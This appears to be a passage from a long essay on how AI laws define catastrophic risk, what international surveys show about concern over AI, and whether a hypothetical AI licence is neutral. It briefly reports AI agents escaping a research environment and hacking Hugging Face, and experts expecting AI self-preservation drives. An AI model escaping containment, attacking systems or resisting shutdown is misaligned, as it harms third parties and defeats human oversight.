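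A year later, OpenAI included manipulation again in the framework it wrote to comply with European rules. The company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. That may be right, since no laboratory test can show how an election campaign will use a model. But this is good evidence that regulators can widen what a company counts as catastrophe by naming a danger, even without setting a numerical threshold.

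### Why have a threshold at all

On their website, Bostrom and Ćirković justify comparing disasters by size on the grounds that attention is scarce and prevention is expensive. OpenAI similarly defends its threshold of thousands of casualties, and adds that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. For example, if half of a 20-person team testing a new model before release spends the month on rude answers, fewer people can check whether it will help with nerve gas.

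Thresholds can also direct a law towards harms that other laws miss. A patient injured by a hospital's program can often sue, and a worker rejected by a biased program may have a claim under discrimination law. Lawsuits are of little use after an engineered pandemic, when the developer could never pay for the damage and many of the claimants are dead. Most American state laws on AI deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, so New York's law fills a gap. California adopted more than a dozen other AI laws along with SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). SB 53's duties add to those in other laws and replace only local rules on the same subject.

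This answers the complaint that SB 53 ignores discrimination, provided the other laws work. How well those laws protect families who wrongly lose their benefits depends on how effectively the families can appeal. In Europe, many of the protections that should have covered them have been delayed.

Narrow definitions also make a law easier to pass. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They added the exemptions for public information, lost share value and federal activity, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before. A bill with a wider definition might have covered more people but failed to become law.

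The drawback of a sharp threshold is that 51 injured people count as a catastrophe and 50 don't. The unsigned post *More on SB 53* makes a similar objection to the law's revenue threshold. For casualties, the problem is smaller than it looks, because developers have to judge the risk in advance and nobody can predict whether an attack would injure 48 people or 55. In practice, the number is a rough guide to how large a disaster to plan for.

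A more serious weakness is that a severity threshold ignores probability. Suppose one fault in a model has a 1% chance of causing an attack that kills 60 people, and another is certain to lead to 40 separate deaths. The expected toll is 0.6 deaths from the first and 40 from the second. Only the first could be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, if regulators consider a 1% chance material. A developer who wanted to save as many lives as possible would fix the second first.

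### A billion dollars in different places

SB 53's threshold for deaths treats people alike wherever they live, but its $1 billion threshold for damage gives more weight to places with expensive property. A large chip factory can cost $20 billion, so a fire that destroyed a twentieth of one would reach the damage threshold. Tuvalu's whole economy produces about $60 million a year, so it could lose everything it makes for 16 years without reaching it.

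A ransomware attack cost Costa Rica 2.4% of its annual output, or roughly $1.7 billion. The same share of Malawi's output would be about $300 million, less than a third of the sum that the law requires, even though Malawians are much poorer and an equal proportional loss would probably do them more harm. Much of the loss from a cyberattack is also lost trade and unpaid wages, which may not count as property.

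A Californian law naturally reflects Californian prices, but OpenAI has copied its figure into a framework for models used worldwide. An assessor who imagines disasters only in rich places will also misjudge the number of deaths. Baum (2022) notes in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that people's vulnerability to ordinary natural hazards depends on factors such as wealth, age, race and housing quality. A pandemic model based on American hospitals would predict too few deaths in a country with one ventilator per million people.

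### Testing other measures

Several other measures could replace or supplement the current ones. The table applies them to five cases, using illustrative cut-offs. "SB 53's numbers" means the law's casualty and monetary thresholds and its single-incident requirement, without its list of conduct.

| Case | 10% of humanity | SB 53's numbers | A tenth of a community dies | Loss of 2% of national income | 100 deaths a year from one system | Permanent loss to a society |
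|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a country of 10,000 dies in one attack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 800,000 people die in a genocide over several months | No | Only if it is one incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One patient dies in each of 500 hospitals | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A cyberattack costs Malawi $300 million | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A fire does $1.2 billion of damage to an American chip factory | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

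No single measure identifies all of the first four cases, but national income and yearly deaths together would. Each has its own problems.

A threshold set as a share of a community's population is the most natural way to recognize the death of a people. The Genocide Convention of 1948 takes a similar approach, protecting national, ethnic, racial and religious groups from destruction "in whole or in part" without setting a minimum number of victims. But genocide requires intent, which an accident with an AI system would lack. The threshold would also require defining a community. If a village counted as one, a bus crash that killed four of its 40 residents would kill a tenth of the community. A minimum size would exclude such cases, but it would also exclude some small peoples. Counting deaths would leave out the loss of a way of life among people who survive.

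A threshold based on national income would count Malawi's losses, but it would be too low for very small countries. Two per cent of Tuvalu's output is $1.2 million, about the loss from a warehouse fire. A law could set two conditions, for instance that losses reach 2% of national income and at least $50 million. National figures also hide losses in poor regions of rich countries. The ruin of a reservation in South Dakota, for example, would barely affect American output.

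Cumulative counts have to allow for how many people use a product. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had a billion users with the same rate, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if it influenced no one. A regulator would have to estimate how many deaths the chatbot had caused, by comparing users with similar non-users or deaths before and after a software change. The regulator would also have to decide what to do about a medical system that kills 500 patients and saves 20,000. Banning it would be foolish, but the developer should still have to fix any fault that can be fixed cheaply.

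Irreversibility has the best claim to single out extinction, since nobody recovers from that. But it would also cover a permanent dictatorship or the death of a language. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, so the criterion depends on whose loss must be permanent. Requiring a permanent loss to humanity leads back to long-run definitions like Baum's and their disputed values. It would also exclude terrible disasters from which a society recovers, as Europe did from the Second World War.

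A sensible law could measure harm differently before and after a model's release. Before release, a developer could look for single large disasters, which it can imagine and test for. After release, it could report cumulative deaths and losses, much as drug companies report side effects, and regulators could compare them with the population and income of the places where they happened. This would cost more than SB 53 does and would require protecting patients' records.

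The two American laws differ in how easily anyone could propose such a change. California reviews its definitions of frontier models and the companies that make them each year, but not its definition of catastrophic risk. New York is setting up an AI office that will publish a report each year from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the law, including the number 50 and the words "a single incident".

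## What surveys show about who shares the priority

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries about AI, but most of their questions are about worry in general or whether AI might threaten humanity. Very few make people choose between preventing a catastrophe and other government priorities, and the ranking claim is about that choice.

### Agreement with the extinction statement

Pollsters have asked people whether they agree with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares three groups who saw the same wording.

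| Who answered | When | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at a public talk at Harvard | March 2026 | 93% before the talk, 96% after |

The people in the last row had chosen to hear Soares present his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers are weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

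The statement makes AI only one priority among several, so the question measures whether voters accept the value claim and believe in the danger, but not whether they accept the ranking claim. Hardly anyone welcomes extinction, so the voters who didn't agree probably doubted the danger or had no opinion.

People respond very differently when they have to choose among risks. In August 2025, YouGov asked people in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and five Western European countries to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, only 9–16% put AI in their top three, while 53–65% included nuclear war, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*.

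The two American results are compatible, since people can agree with the statement about AI and still think another cause of extinction is more likely. The results also come from different samples two years apart, and the most likely cause of extinction isn't necessarily the one that most needs money. But they do show that a large majority agreeing with the statement doesn't mean people put AI first.

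### Worry about AI in general

The broadest surveys don't measure support for either the value claim or the ranking claim. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on 25 countries surveyed by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the 25 countries, the median shares were 34% mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both. These answers don't distinguish people who fear losing their jobs from people who fear extinction.

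GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* comes closer to a question about danger. In July and August 2025, the research company surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets. Respondents rated several possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", as very serious, somewhat serious, not very serious or not at all serious. They rated each problem separately, so they could call all of them very serious. The published figures are for Generation Z, the youngest adults.

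The table compares eight countries that appear in both surveys.

| Country | All adults more concerned than excited (Poushter and colleagues) | Generation Z calling AI's dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 40% |
| Italy | 50% | 13% |
| Brazil | 48% | 23% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 39% |
| South Africa | 30% | 39% |
| Japan | 28% | 12% |
| India | 19% | 40% |
| South Korea | 16% | 21% |

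India is near the bottom of Pew's list but shares the top of GlobeScan's with the United States. This is partly because about a quarter of Indian respondents gave Pew no answer. Among those who answered, 26% were mainly concerned. Pew also interviewed Indians face to face, while GlobeScan reached only people who were online, who had probably heard much more about AI. Age doesn't explain the difference, because in most of Pew's countries the young were less worried than the old.

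Pew's survey did not include China. In GlobeScan's, only 13% of young Chinese called the dangers very serious, a third of the Indian and American figure. However, *Existential threats*, a summary from The Elders, a group of former world leaders, mentions another poll in which 79% of Chinese respondents thought AI development should pause. Many Chinese people may favour caution about a danger they consider only somewhat serious, or the two polls may have reached different people.

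Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports Gallup results published in September 2026 in which more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, the exceptions being the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, quotes Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell, who called worry about AI "a uniquely Western phenomenon" and named the Netherlands, Canada and Britain among the most worried countries. Yet only 16% of young Dutch people told GlobeScan that the dangers were very serious. Diego-Rosell also suspects that the feelings of people already living with stress or war may affect how they answer a question about AI.

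Pew's newer survey reached more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), from the Russian news agency APN, gives figures by country. Concern was highest in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (52% each) and Canada (50%). In every country, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. This is the most consistent worry across countries in these surveys, and it is about distribution, which critics say survival-first framing neglects.

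### AI compared with other threats

In August 2024, The Elders commissioned a poll of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia, about 2,100 in each. 60% saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 76% for climate change and 71% for pandemics. More people were worried when the pollsters named particular dangers, with 81% worried about losing jobs to automation and 80% about cyberattacks that use AI. The Elders do not publish the exact wording of the questions or the AI figures for each country.

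Americans were 19% of the sample, so even if all of them called AI a significant threat, the overall figure implies that at least about half of the respondents in the four poorer countries did too. Many people outside rich countries therefore accept that AI is dangerous. But The Elders compare separate ratings, and "significant threat" could mean unemployment as easily as extinction.

*AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, reports on a June 2026 poll in which the British research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries to select their main concerns for the next five years. Just over a third selected AI development, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. Loss of human control was among the most common fears about AI, along with job losses and misuse, and many respondents described AI "taking control".

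This is the best international evidence of ranking so far, and it gives survival-first framing some support. But almost two-thirds of respondents left AI off their list, and those who included it may have been thinking mostly of jobs. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that the public worried most about misinformation, job losses and privacy, and that fewer people worried about threats to human civilization.

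### What AI researchers say

AI researchers know more about the technology than most people, but they don't agree on priorities either. In late 2025 a team at University College London published results from a survey of researchers in more than 90 countries. Its open question was "What worries you most about AI?" and 3,718 answers went into the analysis. The table gives some of the results from Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

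| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Karanam concludes that researchers' concerns are much more immediate than extinction, which is true of most of them. But only slightly more people worried most about bias, a central subject of AI ethics, than about existential risk. Existential risk, alignment and control together were the greatest worry of up to 7.4%, about the same share as jobs. The results also depend heavily on how the team sorted the answers. "Malicious use" could include a terrorist using AI to make a virus, and few respondents specified what kind of misuse they meant.

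The open question measures ranking, since each researcher had to decide what mattered most. It doesn't show how many would dismiss extinction, because a researcher could think extinction quite possible and still worry more about deepfakes. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%.

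*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar mixture among 111 AI experts. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller than the headlines suggest can sensibly hold both views, but this position is easy to miss in a survey that includes only one of the questions.

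Field attributes much of the disagreement to two views of what AI is, which makes it largely a dispute about facts. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think people can always turn off a system that misbehaves. Those who see future AI as an agent expect it to develop drives such as self-preservation.

The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field suggests that explaining these ideas better would help. But doubt could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people seldom study a danger they find implausible. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the percentages don't reliably represent the whole profession.

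### Why the answers vary so much

Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of poll results, shows that agreement varies widely with the question. It averages 28% for questions about whether people perceive a risk of extinction from AI, 49% for concern about extinction or catastrophe, and 62% for concern about superintelligence and loss of control. The first group of questions covers only two countries and the others ten each, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

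People give up nothing by agreeing with a survey statement. A father can tell a pollster that child poverty, cancer and extinction from AI should all be global priorities without paying more tax for any of them. Separate ratings, like those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, may never show which he would put first.

Survey results also depend on whether questions are open or closed. Respondents who see "extinction" on a list have to decide whether it is worrying, so closed questions can make a danger seem more prominent than it is in people's daily thoughts. Open questions tend to favour familiar problems because respondents write down whatever comes to mind.

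Awareness of AI differs greatly between countries. In Poushter and colleagues' data, 47% of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans. The correlation between awareness and national income per person was 0.81. Fewer than half of Indians and Kenyans said they had heard at least a little about AI. Many people in such countries may form an opinion about AI only when an interviewer asks for one.

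Translation adds to the difficulty. A language may have one word for nervousness before an exam and another for fear of a disaster, and the translator has to choose between them when translating "concerned". Ge and colleagues faced the same problem with the word "control" in English and Chinese.

Polls also reach few of the people with the most reason to distrust other people's priorities. A national sample of 1,000 will include about ten members of an Indigenous people that makes up 1% of the population. Online surveys leave out anyone without internet access, which in a poor country can be most of the rural population. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of polls mainly from North America and Europe, warns against applying its findings elsewhere.

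### Whether concern divides North from South

People in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. In the Public First poll, respondents in Nigeria were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by those in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while respondents in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic. *Ipsos Global Survey* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) reports that about three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trust AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports the same pattern, which remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

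People with high hopes for AI can still fear it. Hampson and colleagues found that support for government regulation was strongest in Africa and the Middle East, where people were also most positive about AI's benefits. A Kenyan nurse who expects AI to improve her clinic might want the government to check it carefully for that reason. African governments put development first in their AI strategies, but 39% of young South Africans and 34% of young Kenyans told GlobeScan that AI's dangers were very serious.

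Worry about AI does not differ consistently between high-income and middle-income countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, an average of 36% of people were mainly concerned in the 16 high-income countries and 32% in the nine middle-income ones, counting each country equally. GlobeScan found the reverse, with 24% of young people in high-income markets and 27% in middle-income ones calling the dangers very serious. Both gaps are much smaller than the differences between individual countries with similar incomes, such as Italy and South Korea in Pew's survey or South Africa and Thailand in GlobeScan's.

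Pew's 2026 survey points to a somewhat clearer divide. A chapter title in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes concerns about AI as "especially widespread in high-income countries". But Brazilians were as concerned as Americans, while in South Korea more people were excited than concerned. Views also differ within the West. YouGov found that 31–36% of people in the English-speaking countries expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 14–27% in Western Europe.

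Nationality may be a poor way to divide people by their views on AI. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed surveys from 29 countries and found that differences between countries explained only about 5–7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest was among people in the same country. The questions were about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery, so attitudes to catastrophe might follow a different pattern. Even so, any single view of AI attributed to "the Global South" will misrepresent many people who live there.

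Worry about AI is therefore not limited to rich countries, and the view that preventing an AI catastrophe matters probably has wide support. But these surveys don't show that most people in any country would put preventing one ahead of other aims, and nobody has properly tested that question across countries.

### A survey that could settle it

A decisive survey would make people choose between priorities. Researchers could show each respondent several pairs of programmes that cost the same, such as the pair below, and ask which one in each pair the government should fund.

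| Result over ten years | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Falls from 5% to 4% | Stays at 5% |
| People whom AI systems wrongly refuse a job, loan or benefit each year | Stays at 10 in 1,000 | Falls to 2 in 1,000 |
| People with access to useful AI in their own language | Stays at 30% | Rises to 40% |

The numbers would vary at random from pair to pair. Researchers could then estimate how much each result contributes to a programme's appeal:

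*V* = *aC* + *bH* + *dA*,

where *C* is the cut in the chance of catastrophe in percentage points, *H* is the number of people in every 1,000 whom the programme protects from wrongful decisions, and *A* is the gain in access in percentage points. The ratio *a*/*b* is the rate at which people exchange one aim for another. If it is 4, they value a one-point cut in the chance of catastrophe as much as protecting 4 people in every 1,000. If it is 8 in another country, people there give catastrophe twice as much weight relative to present harms. This comparison would be fair even if people in one country tend to give higher ratings to everything.

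The survey would have to separate values from beliefs about the odds, since two groups might choose differently only because one doesn't believe the 5% figure. Researchers should first ask respondents for their own estimates, then give randomly chosen groups different starting odds and see whether their choices change. Americans' priorities barely changed in Coleman and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that many people's choices won't change.

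"Catastrophe" needs a definition too. An older American survey, in GovAI's *Appendix B*, defined a global risk as one that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population. In a new survey, researchers could give some respondents that definition and define catastrophe as human extinction for others. They could also tell some respondents that their own country would suffer much more than the rest of the world, or much less. If this information changed people's choices a lot, their apparent concern for humanity would partly be concern for their own country.

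Some survey questions should be about distribution between countries. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) already includes a question for Americans on whether AI will increase the gap between rich and poor countries. Researchers could turn this into a choice by asking respondents whether they would support a safety rule that reduces the risk for everyone but delays cheap AI in poor countries by five years.

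Respondents' choices in a survey have no real consequences. The organizers could change that by setting aside $20,000 in each country and dividing it among safety research, legal help for people harmed by AI, and wider access to AI, according to respondents' votes.

Interviewers would need to meet people face to face where many lack internet access. With 1,500 randomly chosen people per country, the margin of error on a simple percentage would be about 2.5 points, or somewhat more if the interviews took place in a limited number of villages. Indigenous peoples and the poorest districts would need separate samples. An extra 500 people from one group would give a margin of about 4.4 points for that group.

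People who have never used AI could take part in Gallup's worldwide survey. Gallup tested questions on non-users beforehand and found that many gave reasoned answers. A non-user in India, for example, explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data.

The choice of options could favour one side, especially if academics in Oxford or California wrote them all. Researchers should first hold open interviews in every country and add whatever people there bring up. If Māori or Zambian interviewees cared more about owning their data than about access to foreign models, ownership would become a fourth line in the table.

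If Zambians and Swiss people agreed on the odds of catastrophe and made similar trade-offs between that risk and access to AI, it would be hard to argue that putting survival first reflects only the values of the rich. If they agreed on the odds but Zambians would accept a much higher risk in return for access, critics would have evidence for their claim, which they currently lack.

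## Neutral reasons and unequal results in survival-first policy

Even if Zambians and Swiss people had the same priorities, a policy that served those priorities could burden Zambians much more. A government can act for a reason that everyone accepts and still leave some people far worse off than others. Philosophers disagree about whether such a policy is neutral. Their examples mostly concern religion, language and the arts, but survival-first policy raises the same problem, since its defenders usually point to the reason for a policy and its critics to the results.

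### Two ideas of neutrality

Bratu (2015), in *Liberale Neutralität*, explains the two main ideas of neutrality using the examples of Switzerland and a referee. Switzerland was neutral in Europe's great wars because it largely stayed out of them and took no side. A referee has to decide whether a player was offside, and is neutral if the decisions favour neither team.

Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, distinguished two kinds of state neutrality. Justificatory neutrality requires a state to act only for reasons that don't depend on one contested view of the good life. Consequential neutrality requires that its policies not help or hinder some ways of life more than others. Kymlicka was replying to critics who thought that liberal states favour individualists.

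The philosopher John Rawls defended something close to the first idea, which he called neutrality of aim, and gave up the second, neutrality of effect, as "impracticable". In a passage that Tahzib (2019) quotes in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, Rawls argued that any state inevitably influences which beliefs gain followers. For example, freedom of religion makes it harder for a strict sect to keep its members. *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality Objection* reports Richard Arneson's objection that neutrality of effect would require the state to compensate unpopular sects, a policy few liberals would accept.

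Joseph Raz, a critic of neutrality, raised another difficulty, which is that nobody can say whether a policy has unequal effects without choosing a situation to compare it with. In Bratu's example, a state that has supported the majority's religion for centuries decides to stop. The majority loses compared with last year, but not compared with a state that never supported any religion. Raz saw no way to show which comparison is correct.

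### Why a neutral reason may not be enough

Raz also thought that neutrality of justification permits too much, because a state can have a neutral reason for an obviously partial policy. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten imagines legislators who don't know whether the majority's religion is true but make it official because they expect this to increase respect for the state. Their reason is neutral, but followers of other religions would probably not consider the policy neutral.

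A neutral reason can also be a pretext. In 2010 France banned clothing that hides the face in public. A government could defend such a law as a way to help the police identify offenders, but this one made exceptions for health, work, sport, festivals, and artistic and traditional events. *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality Objection* argues that the law's real aim was to stop Muslim women from wearing burqas.

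The article proposes a test from American cases on religious freedom: a state that bans something because of its danger must also ban similar things that are equally dangerous. In 1993 the Supreme Court struck down rules in Hialeah, Florida, that kept a Santería church from sacrificing animals. The city claimed that the carcasses threatened public health, but it let hunters bring home their kill.

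A rule can pass this test and still burden one group much more than others. Oregon banned peyote for everyone. Alfred Smith, a member of the Native American Church, lost his job after taking it as a sacrament, and in 1990 the Supreme Court let the state deny him unemployment benefits.

Michael Pendlebury therefore doubts that reasons and results are as separate as most liberals think. In *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, Lowry (2011) reports his argument that if a policy puts a group at a disadvantage, its members can reasonably find even a neutral reason for the policy less convincing. Lowry applies this to nation-building, which Kymlicka defends. A government might promote one official language so that citizens feel enough solidarity to support generous welfare programmes. It needn't think the majority's language is better than any other. But minorities bear most of the burden of creating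 this solidarity, so the argument should convince them less unless the government also gives them suitable rights. Lowry concludes only that unequal results can sometimes make a justification fail, not that every policy must have equal results.

Patten proposes a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to be equally accommodating to rival ways of life in what it gives people or takes from them. In his example, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many people want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to ever make up a game. The authority has treated both groups equally, even though only the softball players benefit much. By contrast, if a state put a 15% tax on the goods needed for one way of life and a 25% tax on those needed for a rival, it would be treating the rival worse, even if nobody changed their way of life as a result.

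Equal treatment alone doesn't make a policy neutral. *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality Objection* retells a case from the philosopher Chiara Cordelli, in which a state helps every religious and non-religious outlook equally because it believes God demands this. An AI treaty could be partisan in the same way if it gave every country identical terms but its stated purpose was to secure a posthuman future in space.

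### An invented licence

None of these philosophers was discussing AI, and they might disagree with how the tests apply to it. Under a hypothetical rule, no company may release a model above a certain computing limit without a government safety licence. The licensing tests cost the applicant $20 million and take a year. The developer must be able to shut down or retrain every copy, so it can't publish the model's weights. The official reason is that such a model might help kill a great many people, perhaps everyone.

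The rule affects five parties very differently:

- A large developer can easily pay and keeps selling its older models while it waits.
- A start-up has only one model, which is just above the limit.
- The health ministry of a low-income country had planned to adapt a free model to local languages for use in its clinics.
- Some families have lost their benefits because a fraud-detection program wrongly flagged them. The program is far too small to need a licence.
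- A community that regards AI systems as possible kin wants to bring one up in its own care, beyond any company's reach.

Only the community's outlook is a way of life in the usual philosophical sense. The start-up's complaint, for instance, is about competition, not what makes life worth living. But Pendlebury's argument is about disadvantaged groups, so it makes sense to ask how the rule treats all five.

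| Party | Can it accept the reason? (justification) | What happens to it? (effect) | Is the rule equally accommodating to it? (treatment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Yes | Pays, but may face fewer rivals | Yes |
| Start-up | Yes | May close before it sells anything | Yes, if an equal fee counts as equal treatment |
| Health ministry | Yes | Waits a year and then has to pay for access | Doubtful, because only developers can apply |
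| Wrongly accused families | Yes, as a reason for some rule | Share in the lower risk, but still have no benefits | No, if nobody tests the program that harmed them |
| Community that values kinship with machines | Yes, unless the reason is that machines are mere tools | Can't bring up a powerful system on its own terms | No, because the licence allows only company control |

The rule is largely neutral in its justification but far from neutral in its effects. Whether it treats companies neutrally depends partly on what one measures. A fixed fee takes a far larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one. Patten regards an ordinary income tax as evenhanded, though people with higher incomes pay more. A fee set as a share of revenue could therefore also count as equal treatment, and the start-up would much prefer it.

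Raz's difficulty about comparisons also arises. The licence leaves the start-up much worse off than it would be in a market where anyone may release anything. But if nobody has a right to expose strangers to a deadly risk without permission, the start-up has lost nothing it was entitled to, and drug companies have to accept the same reasoning.

The test from the Hialeah case raises doubts about the computing limit. A small model trained on data about viruses might be more dangerous than a huge one trained on novels, but only the huge one would need a licence. The rule also covers only release, so it might not have applied to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which had escaped from a research environment. If officials know about such gaps and leave them open, people who bear the cost of the licence may suspect that safety isn't its only purpose.

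### How far the shared reason goes

Defenders of the licence can start from the claim that survival matters, which nearly everyone accepts. But they need further reasons to rank the rule first, to choose this remedy and to decide how to divide its burdens.

1. Survival is a neutral reason to have some rule about a technology that might kill everyone.
2. Putting that rule ahead of other laws also requires a judgement about the odds of disaster and the weight of present harms.
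3. Choosing this particular licence requires evidence that models above the limit are the dangerous ones, that officials can recognize a dangerous model, and that no less costly rule would work as well.
4. Making particular people bear the cost requires a reason why they should bear it and others shouldn't.

The first step is fairly secure. Rawls (1988), in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, explains that his theory of justice uses some ideas of the good, including primary goods such as liberties and income, which people need whatever their plans. Staying alive is even more basic. Patten similarly argues that a city that protects a synagogue from fire isn't favouring Judaism, because it protects everyone else's buildings too and everyone values that protection. An office that prevents AI catastrophes would be neutral in the same way.

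The fire service also shows why the second step needs more support. A city that spent its whole safety budget on fire engines would not be favouring any religion, but people on a street with frequent burglaries could reasonably complain. Pointing out that they don't want their houses to burn down would not answer them. The wrongly accused families could make the same complaint if the licence took up all the available inspectors.

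The dispute at the third step is mostly about evidence, such as whether computing power is a good measure of danger. Someone who doubts this might prefer stricter security at data centres, or a law that makes developers pay for any damage.

The fourth step can undermine the earlier ones. Suppose two countries have 20 million people each, and the licence lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. This saves an expected 2,000 living people in each country. In the richer country, the year's delay also leads to 200 deaths that a new medical model would have prevented. In the poorer one, where doctors are scarce, it leads to 5,000. The licence therefore saves a net 1,800 lives in the richer country but causes a net loss of 3,000 in the poorer one.

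Even if people in the two countries had identical values and agreed about all the facts, only those in the richer country would have a good reason to accept the licence for their own sake. This is an extreme form of Pendlebury's point. The reason for the rule is neutral, but it doesn't outweigh the burden on the people who bear most of it.

A larger danger would change the result. If the licence lowered the risk by one percentage point, it would save an expected 200,000 people in each country, and both countries should want it despite the delay. Someone who shares Christiano's fears could therefore think that the unequal burdens hardly affect whether the rule is worth having.

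Unequal burdens would still matter in deciding who should pay. A dyke may save everyone in a village, including the poorest farmer, but that doesn't make it fair to build it on that farmer's land without payment. Patten gives the example of a government that puts a special tax on lacrosse because fans will keep playing anyway. Even if the money pays for schools, the tax is unfair because being a lacrosse fan doesn't make someone especially responsible for schools.

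The two developers' own products create the danger, so they are less like the lacrosse fans than like chemical plants that have to pay for filters on their chimneys. The health ministry has a better claim, because it didn't build the model, yet its patients bear a burden for a benefit that everyone in the world shares.

### If every policy fails some test

Having no licence wouldn't be neutral in its effects either. It would suit developers and people willing to take risks, and expose everyone else to a danger they never agreed to. A defender of the licence might say that if no option is neutral in its effects, the licence's lack of neutrality is no objection to it.

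Tahzib has a good answer, that neutrality comes in degrees. A state can be more or less neutral in its reasons, intentions and results. Tahzib doesn't think states should aim for neutrality, but regards this as the most plausible account of it. On this view, unequal results count against a policy even if no policy has perfectly equal ones, and people can use these three measures to compare versions of a licence. If two versions reduce the risk equally and rest on the same reason, but one costs the health ministry much less, that one is more neutral.

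Measuring neutrality by degrees doesn't settle every comparison. Tahzib accepts that there may be no general way to weigh a bad reason against a bad result. For the hypothetical licence, though, legislators could often avoid this problem by reducing the cost to the ministry without increasing the danger. That would improve the results and leave the reason unchanged.

Pendlebury's own position, which he calls moderate neutrality, allows policies that aren't neutral if their supporters can justify them by showing, among other things, that the policies don't unreasonably violate impartiality, equality or consent. Patten similarly treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can override, but those reasons must be stronger when a policy affects something central to people's lives, such as their religion. This requirement would favour the community that values kinship with machines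 over the large developer, since the community's wish to care for an AI system may be part of its religion or its idea of family. Preventing a likely catastrophe could certainly be a strong enough reason even then.

Patten also thinks that people can't demand neutral treatment for an outlook that would deny others the chance to live by theirs. A sect that wanted to release a deadly system to bring about the end of the world would therefore have no claim against the licence.

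These theories are less helpful across borders because they mainly concern what a state owes its own citizens. The country that issues the licence might say it owes a foreign health ministry nothing. An international licence would raise a different problem. Under Rawls's idea of public reason, citizens justify laws to one another in terms they can share. In *Public Reason Revisited*, he accepts that people who reject constitutional democracy will also reject this idea. A treaty that includes such governments can't rely on them to want this kind of justification. It has to offer each of them terms worth accepting, so how the burdens are divided may matter even more than it does within a democracy.

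### Repairing the licence

In nation-building, minority rights make up for some of the disadvantage, and the state can still pursue solidarity. A government could fix the licence similarly, by keeping the safety tests and changing who pays.

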